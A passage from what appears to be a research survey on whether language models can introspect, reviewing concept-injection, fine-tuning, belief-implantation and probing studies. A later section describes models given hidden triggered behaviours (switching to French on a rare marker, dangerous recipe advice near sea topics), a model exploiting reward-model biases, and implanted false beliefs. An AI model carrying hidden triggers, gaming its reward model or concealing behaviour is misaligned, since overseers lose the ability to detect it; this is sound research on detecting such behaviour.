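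The information needed for a correct report was therefore available to the model, but the adapter may have created the link between that information and the model's words. The perfect score is also not evidence that the state is pain, because the adapter learned that word from the training data and would presumably have learned "joy" for the same vector just as easily.

A second experiment tested new concepts. Ferrara trained adapters on pain, fear, joy, ocean, bread and one random direction, then tested them on five directions left out of training. The adapted models still scored 100% on the six trained directions. On the new ones, Qwen 7B was right in 0% to 6% of trials and Llama in none. The table shows the wrong answers under the trained wording.

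| New direction | Closest trained direction (cosine in Qwen, Llama) | Qwen 7B's usual answer | Llama 8B's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Pain (0.51, 0.44) | Pain, in every trial | Pain, in 80% |
| Anger | Fear (0.53, 0.58) | Fear, in 70% | Fear in 49%, otherwise nothing |
| Calm | None close | Nothing | Nothing, in every trial |
| Music | None close | Joy | Nothing, in every trial |
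| Second random direction | None close | Nothing | Nothing, in every trial |

Most of these errors fit a simple rule in which a new vector gets the label of a trained one if the two are close enough, and otherwise counts as nothing. A person who had learned to report pain by attending to it would be unlikely to call all sadness pain.

But the options on the list included "sadness" and "anger", and the training never rewarded either answer. As Ferrara points out, the adapter may have learned to read states more generally and also to avoid those words. Qwen's results under the first-person wording, which the adapter hadn't been trained on, favour this explanation. Qwen named anger correctly in 51% of trials and sadness in 17.5%, which a fixed mapping from six vectors to six labels probably couldn't do. Llama, however, showed no such improvement.

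### Training on hundreds of concepts

Six directions may be too few to learn from. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used 500 concepts from 21 categories to train seven chat models to report when a concept vector had been injected and to name the concept. They injected each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. For negative examples, they used unaltered activations, random vectors of matched length, and prompts that suggested a different concept from the injected one.

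In tests on 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the models gave a false alarm on unaltered inputs. Results varied a good deal between models, and Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of the injections.

The paper dates from November 2025. The project's early results covered one model, DeepSeek 7B, which detected 95% of injections of new concepts and named 85%. In the current version, which covers seven models, DeepSeek 7B detects 50.0% and names 38.9%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa say they do not fully understand why some architectures learn the task better than others. The details of training and testing must matter too, since the figures for this one model differ so much.

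Training on many concepts evidently teaches a model to name new ones, at least when it can answer in its own words. Part of this success may come from ordinary steering, because the vector is at the token where the answer begins. A model could also detect a new concept, though not name it, from something that all the concept vectors share. The baseline words were 152 common items such as tables, shirts and bread, so the vector for a concept outside those categories may include a trace of "not an everyday object", whatever else it contains.

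The trained model detected injections at strengths closer to natural conditions than Lindsey's best settings were. In Gemma 2 9B, it detected 0% of injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1, which is their original size, and 94% at 2.

### New ways of inducing the state, and new tasks

All of these vectors came from the same method. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also computed vectors for the concepts by ten other methods, scaled them to the same length, and measured how similar their directions were to those of the vectors used in training.

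| How the vector was computed | Cosine with the training method | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (used in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The trained model detects a vector from a new method if it points in nearly the same direction as the old method's vector, and otherwise almost always misses it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training produced a detector for certain directions and not for anomalies in general. Their conclusion is right for this model, but their training data encouraged such narrow detection. The model learned to answer "no" to random vectors, even though these also altered its activations. Training with random vectors as positive examples might have produced a broader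 detector.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained Llama 3.2 1B to identify which of ten sentences had received an injection, and training with random vectors worked much less well than training with concept vectors. On new concepts, the model's accuracy was 9.6% before training, 60.6% after training with concept vectors, and 14.9% after training with random vectors. Transfer between layers was also limited. A model trained only on injections at one early layer averaged 28.2% across layers, less than half the score of the model trained on injections at varied layers.

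In the same study, researchers trained models only to locate injections, then asked which of two sentences had received the stronger one. Chance was 50%, and a model that always picked the first sentence would also score 50%, because the researchers swapped the strengths between the sentences. Llama 1B's average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which the researchers regard as generalisation to an untrained task. However, the first score means the model must have tended to choose the weaker injection before training, and the second is close to chance. Its score at the best combination of layer and strength rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is stronger evidence of transfer. The 3B and 8B models had already reached 100% at their best settings without training, and their averages stayed below 50%.

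Locating an injection and finding the stronger of two injections are also very similar tasks. A model that has learned to point to the most disturbed sentence can do both without learning anything new.

### From injected states to natural ones

No published study appears to have trained a model to report injected states and then tested it on natural ones. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* lists transfer to naturalistic settings as an open question. The closest positive result is in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), where GPT-4o learned to report decision weights that fine-tuning had given it, and its reports of weights it already had also improved. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), adapters trained on labelled fine-tuned models then described other fine-tuned models, which is transfer between induced states.

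There is a reason to expect poor transfer from injections. Fonseca Rivera and Africa work out what the best possible detector would do if natural activations for a prompt x followed a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and covariance Σ. It would compute

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(x))

and report an injection of v when s exceeds a threshold. The detector subtracts what the prompt would lead one to expect, then looks for a remainder in the direction v, giving more weight to directions in which natural activations vary little. How easily it can detect an injection depends on

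SNR = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

This is the Mahalanobis length of the added vector, so the easiest injections to detect are those that go furthest beyond natural variation.

For unaltered activations, s has a mean of zero, however strongly the prompt makes the model represent the concept. If the threshold allows one false alarm in 1,000, the detector will report about one natural state in 1,000. A real network may not compute anything this exact, but the trained models showed the sharp dependence on strength and direction that the formula predicts.

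The training labels also favour detecting injections over reporting internal states in general. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models, and when Macar and colleagues trained their bias vector, the correct answer on an unaltered trial was "no", whatever the model was representing at the time. One of Fonseca Rivera and Africa's controls hints at the effect. They injected one concept into Gemma while the system prompt brought up another. The model named the injected concept in 70% of trials and never named the one from the prompt, although the prompt had presumably led it to represent that concept too. This is correct behaviour for an injection detector, but a model that reported its states in general would have had two concepts to mention.

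A training task without this bias would require the model to identify the concept it is representing, or how strongly, and would treat the answer the same way whether the state came from an injection or from the text. Ferrara's training came closer because his adapter learned to name states, but his tasks were neutral, so the correct answer on an unaltered trial was always "nothing". Even with better labels, training may change the states it is meant to reveal. After training, Fonseca Rivera and Africa's Gemma 2 9B fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and their Qwen 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. An accurate report from such a model would describe the retrained model, which might no longer have the original's goals or dispositions.

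The missing test could use the ten-turn conversations from Martorell and Bianchi. A researcher could steer a model towards different levels of interest or happiness, train it to rate the level it had before the question, and then turn the steering off. If its ratings in new conversations followed the earlier probe readings more closely than before training, something it learned would have carried over to natural states. The improvement might only mean that training had made the model better at reading conversations, so a second model with the same training would have to rate the first one from the transcript alone.

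## States created by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model a preference, a habit or a factual belief. During the test, the model's own weights produce every activation from ordinary text. These states therefore lack the most obviously artificial feature of injected concepts, which is a vector added while the model answers.

The state is still an induced one, however. Suppose a report R depends on the state S and the question q through a computation f, which in turn depends on the weights W:

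R = f_W(S, q)

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and so changes both the state and the computation that produces the report. A model trained to take risks might call itself a risk-taker because it detects its new preference, or because the same training made that sentence more likely. Keeping self-descriptions out of the training examples ensures that the model isn't copying them, but doesn't rule out the second explanation. Training on thousands of examples about one subject may also create a state that is narrower or stronger than any the model would learn from ordinary text.

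### Models that describe a trained tendency

Much of this work builds on an experiment by Betley, Bao and colleagues, *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned some models always to choose the riskier of two options and others always to choose the safer one, without labelling any option as risky. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse. As *Self-Interpretability* explains, the models could not have copied this answer, because neither the prompt nor the training examples stated it. They may have had introspective access to the tendency, or the training that gave them the tendency may also have taught them to describe themselves that way.

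Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments on open-weight models. One involved risky bets and another writing insecure code. In the third, the model learned to get the other person in a conversation to say a secret word while avoiding the word in its own messages. The table shows how often the models' answers counted as self-aware.

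| What the model learned | Typical question | Self-aware answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky bets | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
| Insecure code | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 85% |
| Making the user say "ring" | "What word do you want the user to say?" | 66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | The same | 56% |

A very small change to the model was enough for these results. Bozoukov and colleagues altered one matrix in one layer, using an adapter of rank 1. Such an adapter adds

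α(a·x)b

to the output of the matrix, where x is the input, a and b are learned vectors and α is a fixed scale. Since a·x is a single number, the adapter can only push along the direction b, by an amount that depends on the input. An adapter spread across all the layers did no better on bets or code, though it did somewhat better on the word game (72% and 68%).

The learned directions for risk and for insecure code were nearly at right angles. When the researchers applied the risk vectors to a model and asked about its code, at most 22% of its answers counted as self-aware. When they applied the insecure-code vectors and asked about risk, at most 11% did. Each direction works mainly for its own subject, so training doesn't seem to have strengthened a general ability to introspect.

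The perfect score on risk is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. "Risk or safety?" is itself a choice between a risky option and a safe one, so the model could answer correctly just by choosing the risky option, as it has learned to do. The question about code is better in this respect, because saying "insecure" is different from writing insecure code. A useful control would ask the fine-tuned model what another person or model prefers. If it answered "risk" there too, its answer about itself would show little self-knowledge.

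### One vector for the tendency and the description

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what such fine-tuning adds to the activations. They trained Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices with an adapter at a single layer, then recorded what the adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The 40 additions lay almost exactly along one line, so the adapter had in effect learned a steering vector, which it applied to both texts.

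The researchers then kept the weights fixed and trained a steering vector directly on the same choices, adding it only at the last token before the answer. This vector worked at least as well as the adapter, producing both the tendency and the correct description of it.

Because no weights changed in this version, the computation that connects a risky disposition to the report "I am risky" must already have been in the original model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents risk as a general concept, that many of its circuits use this representation, and that training amplifies it.

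But the result also makes fine-tuning look less natural. If fine-tuning adds a nearly constant vector, the later layers receive something very like h + α·v, as in concept injection. The same doubts about hidden pathways and distance from natural activations then apply, though the vector is now stored in the weights.

The vector may also make the model call itself cautious simply by making words about caution more likely. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector from safe training, the top words included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", along with similar words in other languages. Lindsey requires a metacognitive representation in order to exclude this kind of direct translation from state to word.

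Even if one vector changes both the choices and the description, the model may not derive the description from the choices. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, examined behaviour and self-report separately in four open-weight chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks, in which the model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. They measured self-report with two questionnaires developed for people, one about personality and one about willingness to take risks.

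The steering vectors came from four kinds of material. The table gives the median effect of each kind, in multiples of the standard deviation of random vectors' effects. Effects below 3.5 count as noise.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
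| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the model's own choices changed its behaviour and barely affected its self-reports, while vectors from descriptions of people did the reverse. Task instructions seemed to affect both, but when Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface features, such as a general push towards larger quantities, only 32% of the instructions' effect on behaviour remained. They could also make the model report one attitude to risk and act on the opposite one by combining a vector that changes behaviour with one that changes self-reports, using opposite signs. This worked for 69% to 89% of the combinations.

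These results seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, probably because the states were different. Wang and colleagues trained on many kinds of risky choice, so only a fairly general concept of risk would have fitted them all. A vector from a single card game can succeed by representing "turn over more cards". The vectors from the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect on the other gambling task. A model with such a narrow disposition might be right not to call itself a risk-taker on a questionnaire. Still, a change in self-report alone doesn't show that the disposition has changed.

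### Reporting randomly chosen preferences

A single word such as "risky" is easy to produce by accident, so a stricter test would ask for details. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between two condos, for example, and Thor between two refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height or floor area, and each character gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The character chose the option with the higher value of

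U(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

where oᵢ is the normalised value of the option on attribute i and ωᵢ is its weight. The training data contained 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

The researchers then gave the models 50 new decisions for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. These weights correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones, so the training had mostly worked. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models a pair of options and asked them to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without choosing between the options. The models could not look back at their own choices, and common sense was little help, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

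The researchers fine-tuned the models a second time to report weights, using the intended values as the correct answers. They trained on half of the characters and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models used.

| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the fine-tuned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
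| Fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned model, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights for new characters, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights for new characters, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The estimates of the learned weights also contain some error, which would lower all of the correlations a little. Plunkett and colleagues mention that the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

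The last two rows bear most directly on natural states. Neither round of training included these characters, so the models had to rely on their existing ideas about, for example, what Jean Valjean looks for in a cereal. Training on induced weights also made the reports about these native weights more accurate.

Unlike random weights, native weights can be guessed from general knowledge. Most people could guess whether Jean Valjean would care about the price of cereal, and a model could make the same guess without consulting the process that drives its choices. The training may have taught the models to turn such guesses into numbers on the right scale. If another model with the same training could predict GPT-4o's native weights just as accurately, the improvement would not be evidence of privileged access.

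A vector that just means "risk" can't explain the results for random weights, because the models had learned 500 of them for 100 characters. But the characters' names could play a similar role. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model learned facts about a city identified only by a codename. Adding a vector only at the codename was often sufficient for the model to answer further questions about the city. The name "Macbeth" might likewise make a model recall a set of stored facts that includes "wants low ceilings".

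### Stored self-knowledge and monitoring

Singh and colleagues note that the models' reports of decision weights may come from stored self-knowledge and not from monitoring the decision as it happens. Similarly, a person asked why she chose a flat can recall weighing the light against the noise, or she can reply that she always goes for quiet places. The second answer may be true, but she would give it even if she had chosen differently this time. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught the models to report the weights as a side effect, without any looking inward, and that they did not test whether the models introspect.

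The prompts were meant to encourage monitoring by giving the model a pair of options to consider before it reported the weights. But a model asked only about the weights doesn't have to work out which flat Macbeth would prefer. Removing the options and asking what Macbeth cares about in general would test whether that step matters. If the reports were just as accurate, the models wouldn't have needed to make a decision to report the weights.

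The two explanations predict different reports if the decision process changes after training. Suppose Macbeth's learned weight for natural light is +80, and an experimenter then steers the model until its choices imply a weight of −20. A model that monitors its decisions should report a weight near −20, while one that relies on stored self-knowledge should still report +80. The experimenter would also need a control to check that the steering vector doesn't simply make the model talk about darkness.

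Fine-tuning experiments usually compare two models, one trained to take risks and one trained to avoid them. The models' descriptions of themselves differ as expected, which resembles Lindsey's grounding criterion. But this comparison shows only that the description depends on the training, not that it would change if the same model were in a different state when it answered.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors derived from the model's own choices dramatically changed its gambling but hardly changed its description of itself. This is consistent with the model describing itself from stored self-knowledge. The narrowness of the vectors could also explain the result, so the question remains open.

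Stored self-knowledge can still be useful. If a model has a stable preference and a correct stored description of it, a user may not care that the model's report came from the description rather than the preference itself. But, as Morris and Plunkett noted, stored self-knowledge is less likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations. For example, a jailbreak can change the model's behaviour without changing the description.

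The distinction matters less for beliefs, because a factual belief is largely stored information. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical account on which people answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. A model asked whether it believes that cakes bake at 450°F can likewise answer by thinking about cakes. This should work equally well for implanted and natural beliefs, so accurate reports of one are decent evidence about the other. But such reports are weak evidence of introspection, because the model can produce them without examining itself.

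### How real an implanted belief is

All of this assumes that fine-tuning creates a real belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how closely implanted facts resemble ordinary knowledge. Their main method starts with a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model turns the description into about 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a tag that the model was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brought up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

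The implanted facts ranged from plausible news (Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS) to blatant errors (gravity follows an inverse cube law). The researchers tested whether the model would use a fact without being asked about it by setting tasks where the fact mattered indirectly. For instance, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. The implanted facts affected the answers on these tasks, but less reliably when they were blatantly false.

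The models also defended most of the beliefs through four rounds of debate with another model. In a separate test with Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. When a system prompt merely stated the false fact, the model behaved similarly on ordinary tasks but often abandoned the fact when challenged.

The blatant falsehoods were less stable. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a passage stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false. There is no simple answer to whether this model believes the law, so its self-report can't clearly be scored as right or wrong.

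The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, using general knowledge. These probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts that the implanted ones had replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any direction in the activations could reveal an implanted falsehood. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 true facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these facts and tested it on the remaining one.

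These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. By this measure, only the most plausible implanted beliefs looked like ordinary knowledge. However, the model may still believe a fact that the probes identify as false. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes relied partly on traces of this style.

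One of the pressure tests is close to an introspection test. It told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, and asked it to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught." The answers hardly changed. If the implanted belief had fully replaced the old one, they were accurate reports. But in the smaller model, the probes could distinguish most of the false facts from real knowledge. The larger model may also represent them differently but be unable to use that difference in its answers, just as Ferrara's models failed to report a pain vector that a probe could easily detect. Training the 8B model to say which of its beliefs were implanted, then testing it on new ones, would show whether it can use that information in its reports.

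### Traces that narrow training leaves

A natural belief is inactive most of the time. A model that knows the capital of France presumably doesn't represent Paris while it reads about baking. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that beliefs and habits from narrow fine-tuning are different. They compared the activations of a model before and after fine-tuning on the same unrelated text:

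δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They averaged this difference over 10,000 samples of web text, at each of the first five tokens and at the middle layer of the network. When they added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data. A model trained on false facts about cakes wrote recipes, and one trained to give risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke by promoting high-growth stocks. This suggests that fine-tuning also changed the models' activations on unrelated text, since otherwise the average should have contained little about the training subject.

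The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word as part of a game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. A GPT-5 agent had to work out what each model had learned. With the activation differences and five questions to the model, it identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

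Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its error by representing that subject constantly. When they replaced this part of the activation with the original model's value, predictions got worse on the training data in all three models they tested and improved on ordinary text in two of them. Chat tuning, which uses much more varied data, left little or no trace.

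This affects self-reports because the trace is presumably also present when the model answers the introspective question. If a model represents cakes at every token, it may mention cakes when asked whether anything about it is unusual, as a steered model would. A natural belief with the same content would not prompt the model in this way, so tests on narrowly fine-tuned models could easily overstate how well models report their beliefs or desires.

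Mixing ordinary text into the training data is a fairly effective way to reduce the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about the false fact and added different amounts of web text. Even 4,000 unrelated samples greatly reduced the trace. With 40,000, the mixture that Slocum and colleagues used, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general purpose of the training. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, with the largest loss in Llama 3.2 1B and much smaller losses in the other two models. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns what it should, but they cannot rule out other remaining artefacts.

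The remedy also suggests a test that nobody seems to have run on self-reports. A researcher could train several models to have the same tendency, mixing in more ordinary text for each, and compare only those that show the tendency equally strongly. If their self-reports became less accurate as the trace faded, the earlier accuracy would have depended on the trace. The decision weights in *Self-Interpretability* should be less vulnerable to this problem than a single trait such as risk-seeking, because no one preference fits all 100 characters. Constantly representing low ceilings, for example, would not help a model describe how it chooses refrigerators for Thor.

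### Hidden behaviours and hidden goals

Self-reports would be most valuable if they revealed something that a model's ordinary behaviour does not. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) fine-tuned or collected versions of Qwen3 14B with seven hidden behaviours, most of which appear only under a narrow condition. One model switches to French when the prompt contains a rare marker. Another, trained on fish recipes that included poisonous ingredients, gives dangerous advice when the conversation turns to the sea.

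The models don't report these behaviours by default. In earlier work with a similar result, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when a trigger was present. The model learned the behaviour almost perfectly, but it did worse than the original model when asked whether it had such a hidden trigger. Betley and colleagues had some success with similar questions.

These failures are poor evidence about whether a model can monitor its current state. When a question contains no trigger, the hidden behaviour is not operating, so even a model that monitored itself perfectly would have nothing to report. To answer correctly, it would need stored knowledge of what it does when the trigger is present. A fairer test of monitoring would include the trigger in the prompt and ask the model what it is about to do, before it has written anything.

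Kutsyk and Zieliński made the models report their behaviours by training an adapter for each one. They computed a behaviour direction by averaging the model's activations at the end of prompts from its training data and subtracting the average for ordinary prompts. The adapter learned to keep this direction active while the model answered general questions about itself. Another part of the training kept the answers in plain English, so that the model would describe speaking French instead of starting to speak it.

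They put 100 questions to each model and sampled five answers to each, counting a question as a success if any of the five described the right behaviour. The average success rate was 66%, including a control model with nothing to hide. This measure is generous. If the five answers were independent and each had a probability p of being right, the success rate would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵

which reaches 66% when p is only about 19%. About 29% of all the answers described some distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an earlier method, which trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours. On the same models it had an average success rate of 39% and produced false descriptions in 59% of answers. It was right every time about a model that inserts French phrases and never about the one that switches to French entirely.

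Kutsyk and Zieliński tested whether their adapter was just summarising the training data by applying it to five stages in the training of the French-switching model. They measured how much more French the model used with the trigger than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the first two stages, the difference was at most 0.26, and the adapter succeeded on at most 8% of questions. From the third stage on, the difference was at least 0.70, and the adapter succeeded on more than 50%. The adapter's reports therefore depended on what the model had learned to do, not only on its training examples.

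The self-reports may not have depended on the model examining itself, though. Early in training, the trigger does not yet lead the model to answer in French, so the behaviour direction contains little about French. Later in training, the direction does contain this information, and the adapter keeps it active during the self-report. This is close to injecting "French" and asking the model what it notices. A random direction produced no reports, which fits this reading. However, steering alone with the same directions also failed on the one dataset the researchers tried, so the adapter must contribute something else.

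None of these seven behaviours is much like a goal. Switching to French is a triggered habit, and the model doesn't need to plan for it or pursue it by different means. The secret-word game comes closer, because the model has to work towards a result over several turns. The model's reports about the game were less accurate than those about bets or code, but that training didn't reward it for denying its aim when asked. *Introspection Adapters* includes one model with a general tendency to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. This tendency could influence almost any conversation, so it might be active when someone asks about it, unlike a habit that needs a trigger.

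## Natural states measured with probes, and the problem of cues in the input

A researcher can also test introspection without changing the model's weights or activations. Ordinary text puts the model into some state, a probe measures it, and the researcher compares the measurement with the model's report. The state is natural by definition, so the doubts about steering vectors and narrow training don't apply. But the text usually reveals what the state is, so a model that reports sadness after reading about a funeral may only have inferred that funerals are sad.

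The text in fact determines the state completely. If X is all the text up to some token and S is the activation there, then for an unaltered model

S = F(X)

Somebody with a copy of the weights could always work out S from X, so a report of a natural state can't contain information that the text lacks. For natural states, privileged access has to mean that the model recovers the state more reliably than an outsider with no more computation, which is how Song and colleagues define it. A simple measure is

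advantage = P(the model's report is right) − P(an outside reader's guess is right)

where the reader sees the text but not the activations.

Injection makes this measure easy to use. The state becomes F(X, v), and the experimenter chooses the vector v without regard to the text, so the reader can only guess at random. Any accuracy the model achieves above chance is then an advantage, but S is no longer a state that X would have produced. With a natural state, the reader might be right 80% of the time. A model that can't introspect could then also score 80%, and a model that introspects perfectly would have an advantage of only 20 percentage points. Evidence of privileged access is therefore harder to get with natural states.

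### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed a method from neuroscience called *neurofeedback*, in which people watch a live measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Their version for language models works as follows:

1. Choose a direction in activation space at one layer.
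2. Let the model process a sentence, average its activations over the tokens, and project the average onto the direction.
3. Turn the result into a label, such as 0 for low and 1 for high.
4. Show the model many sentences with their labels, then ask it to label a new one.

Nobody told the model what the labels meant. The sentences came from the ETHICS dataset and describe moral or immoral acts in the first person. One direction came from a logistic regression trained to separate the moral sentences from the immoral ones. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and most of these have no obvious meaning.

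Llama 3.1 8B labelled new sentences more accurately as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on components that explain a lot of the variation than on those that explain little. It still fell well short of the best score possible from its activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the model can monitor its activations, but only within a "metacognitive space" much smaller than the full activation space.

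But a model can do well on the moral direction without monitoring its internal states. If kind acts are labeled 1 and cruel acts 0, it can label the next sentence by whether the act described is kind or cruel. Singh and colleagues point out that a model also uses its own activations to classify the sentiment of a text, which nobody calls introspection.

They tested this explanation with two controls. In the first, they shuffled the moral labels before training the logistic regression. The new direction had nothing to do with morality, but it was still a definite property of the activations, so a model with access to them could in principle report it. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label, and the results for Llama 3.1 70B and a 7B Qwen model were similar.

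The second control was for the principal components. Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the average of each sentence's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. This average contains rough information about which words are in the sentence, but not about their order or anything the model computes from them. With the same number of labelled examples, the classifier matched or beat the model.

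The controls show that a model could have produced the original results without privileged access, not that models lack such access. The shuffled direction may be beyond the reach of any plausible form of introspection. A person who can tell that she is hungry couldn't say whether some arbitrary combination of her neurons was unusually active, and a model might likewise have access only to directions that mean something. But a reader can guess the value of a meaningful direction from the text, so a model could also succeed by reading. The choice of direction therefore involves the same trade-off between ruling out cues in the text and testing something the model could plausibly introspect on.

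### Competing beliefs

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines states closer to the beliefs a user might ask about. The prompts contained a claim that conflicted with the model's knowledge, for example that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York. Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 27B then reasoned about the question before answering.

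To measure how strongly the model represented each answer, the researchers took activations from its reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a separate run. There, the activation replaced the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the model continued the text. The score ψ is 1 if the continuations mention the answer and 0 if they don't. *Belief dominance* is the average over the n tokens and L layers examined:

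BD(answer) = (1 ÷ nL) · Σ ψ(h, answer)

The measure changed with the prompts as one would expect. In Gemma, the true answer led by a median of 0.45 when the prompt contained nothing false, and the false answer led by 0.35 when the prompt included it as a fact. In Llama, the true answer stayed ahead, but its lead fell from 0.61 to 0.21.

For the self-report test, the researchers sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high. They showed the model 30 questions with their labels, described the labels as a "brain activation" score, and asked it to label a new question. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The models scored between 42% and 54% on factual questions. On a second task, which asked what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, Gemma scored 39% to 43% and Llama was barely above chance.

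Singh and colleagues then tried to predict the labels for the factual questions from names alone. Their classifiers received only the input embeddings of two names, either the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome") or the true and false answers ("Paris" and "Rome"). Nothing else in the input indicated that the prompt contained a false claim.

| Dominance score to predict | Model's own report | Classifier, subject and false answer | Classifier, true and false answers |
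|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, Llama | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| False answer, Llama | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| True answer, Gemma | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| False answer, Gemma | 42% | 50% | 48% |

They suspect that the classifiers pick up something as simple as how often a name occurs in ordinary text, which is known to affect how well models recall facts and whether they follow the prompt. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifiers learned from up to 450 examples and the models from only 30. The classifiers' results show that the names contain enough information to reach the models' scores, but a classifier with 30 examples might have done worse. Giving the same 30 examples to a different language model would better test whether the original model has any advantage.

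Timing is also a problem, because the dominance scores come from runs in which the model reasoned about the question, but in the self-report test it gives a label without reasoning. Most of the state it is supposed to report has therefore not occurred when it answers. A correct label would be a prediction about how such questions usually affect the model, which is closer to stored self-knowledge than to monitoring.

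Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also ran a version in which they injected an activation that represents the false answer while the model read the question, and left the text unchanged. Gemma's "high" labels for the false answer rose from 17% to 47% on factual questions. No outside reader could have predicted that change from the text, so this version deals with cues in the text, but only by inducing the state. Singh and colleagues add that a model that bases its label on the names alone would respond the same way, because the injection disturbs its representation of a name.

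### Keeping the visible text constant

Aoki and colleagues looked for a way to remove the cues without adding anything to the activations. They studied whether models can control their activations, rather than whether they can report them. Ji-An and colleagues had found that models could push their activations in a chosen direction when asked to write a sentence that imitates one of the labels. But a model that has seen kind sentences labeled 1 can do this just by writing a kind sentence of its own, which shifts its activations in that direction.

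In the redesigned test, the model has to write the same given sentence on each of 50 turns and receives a score after each one. It knows only that it should make the score as high as possible. In one condition the score is

score = ⌊100·p⌋

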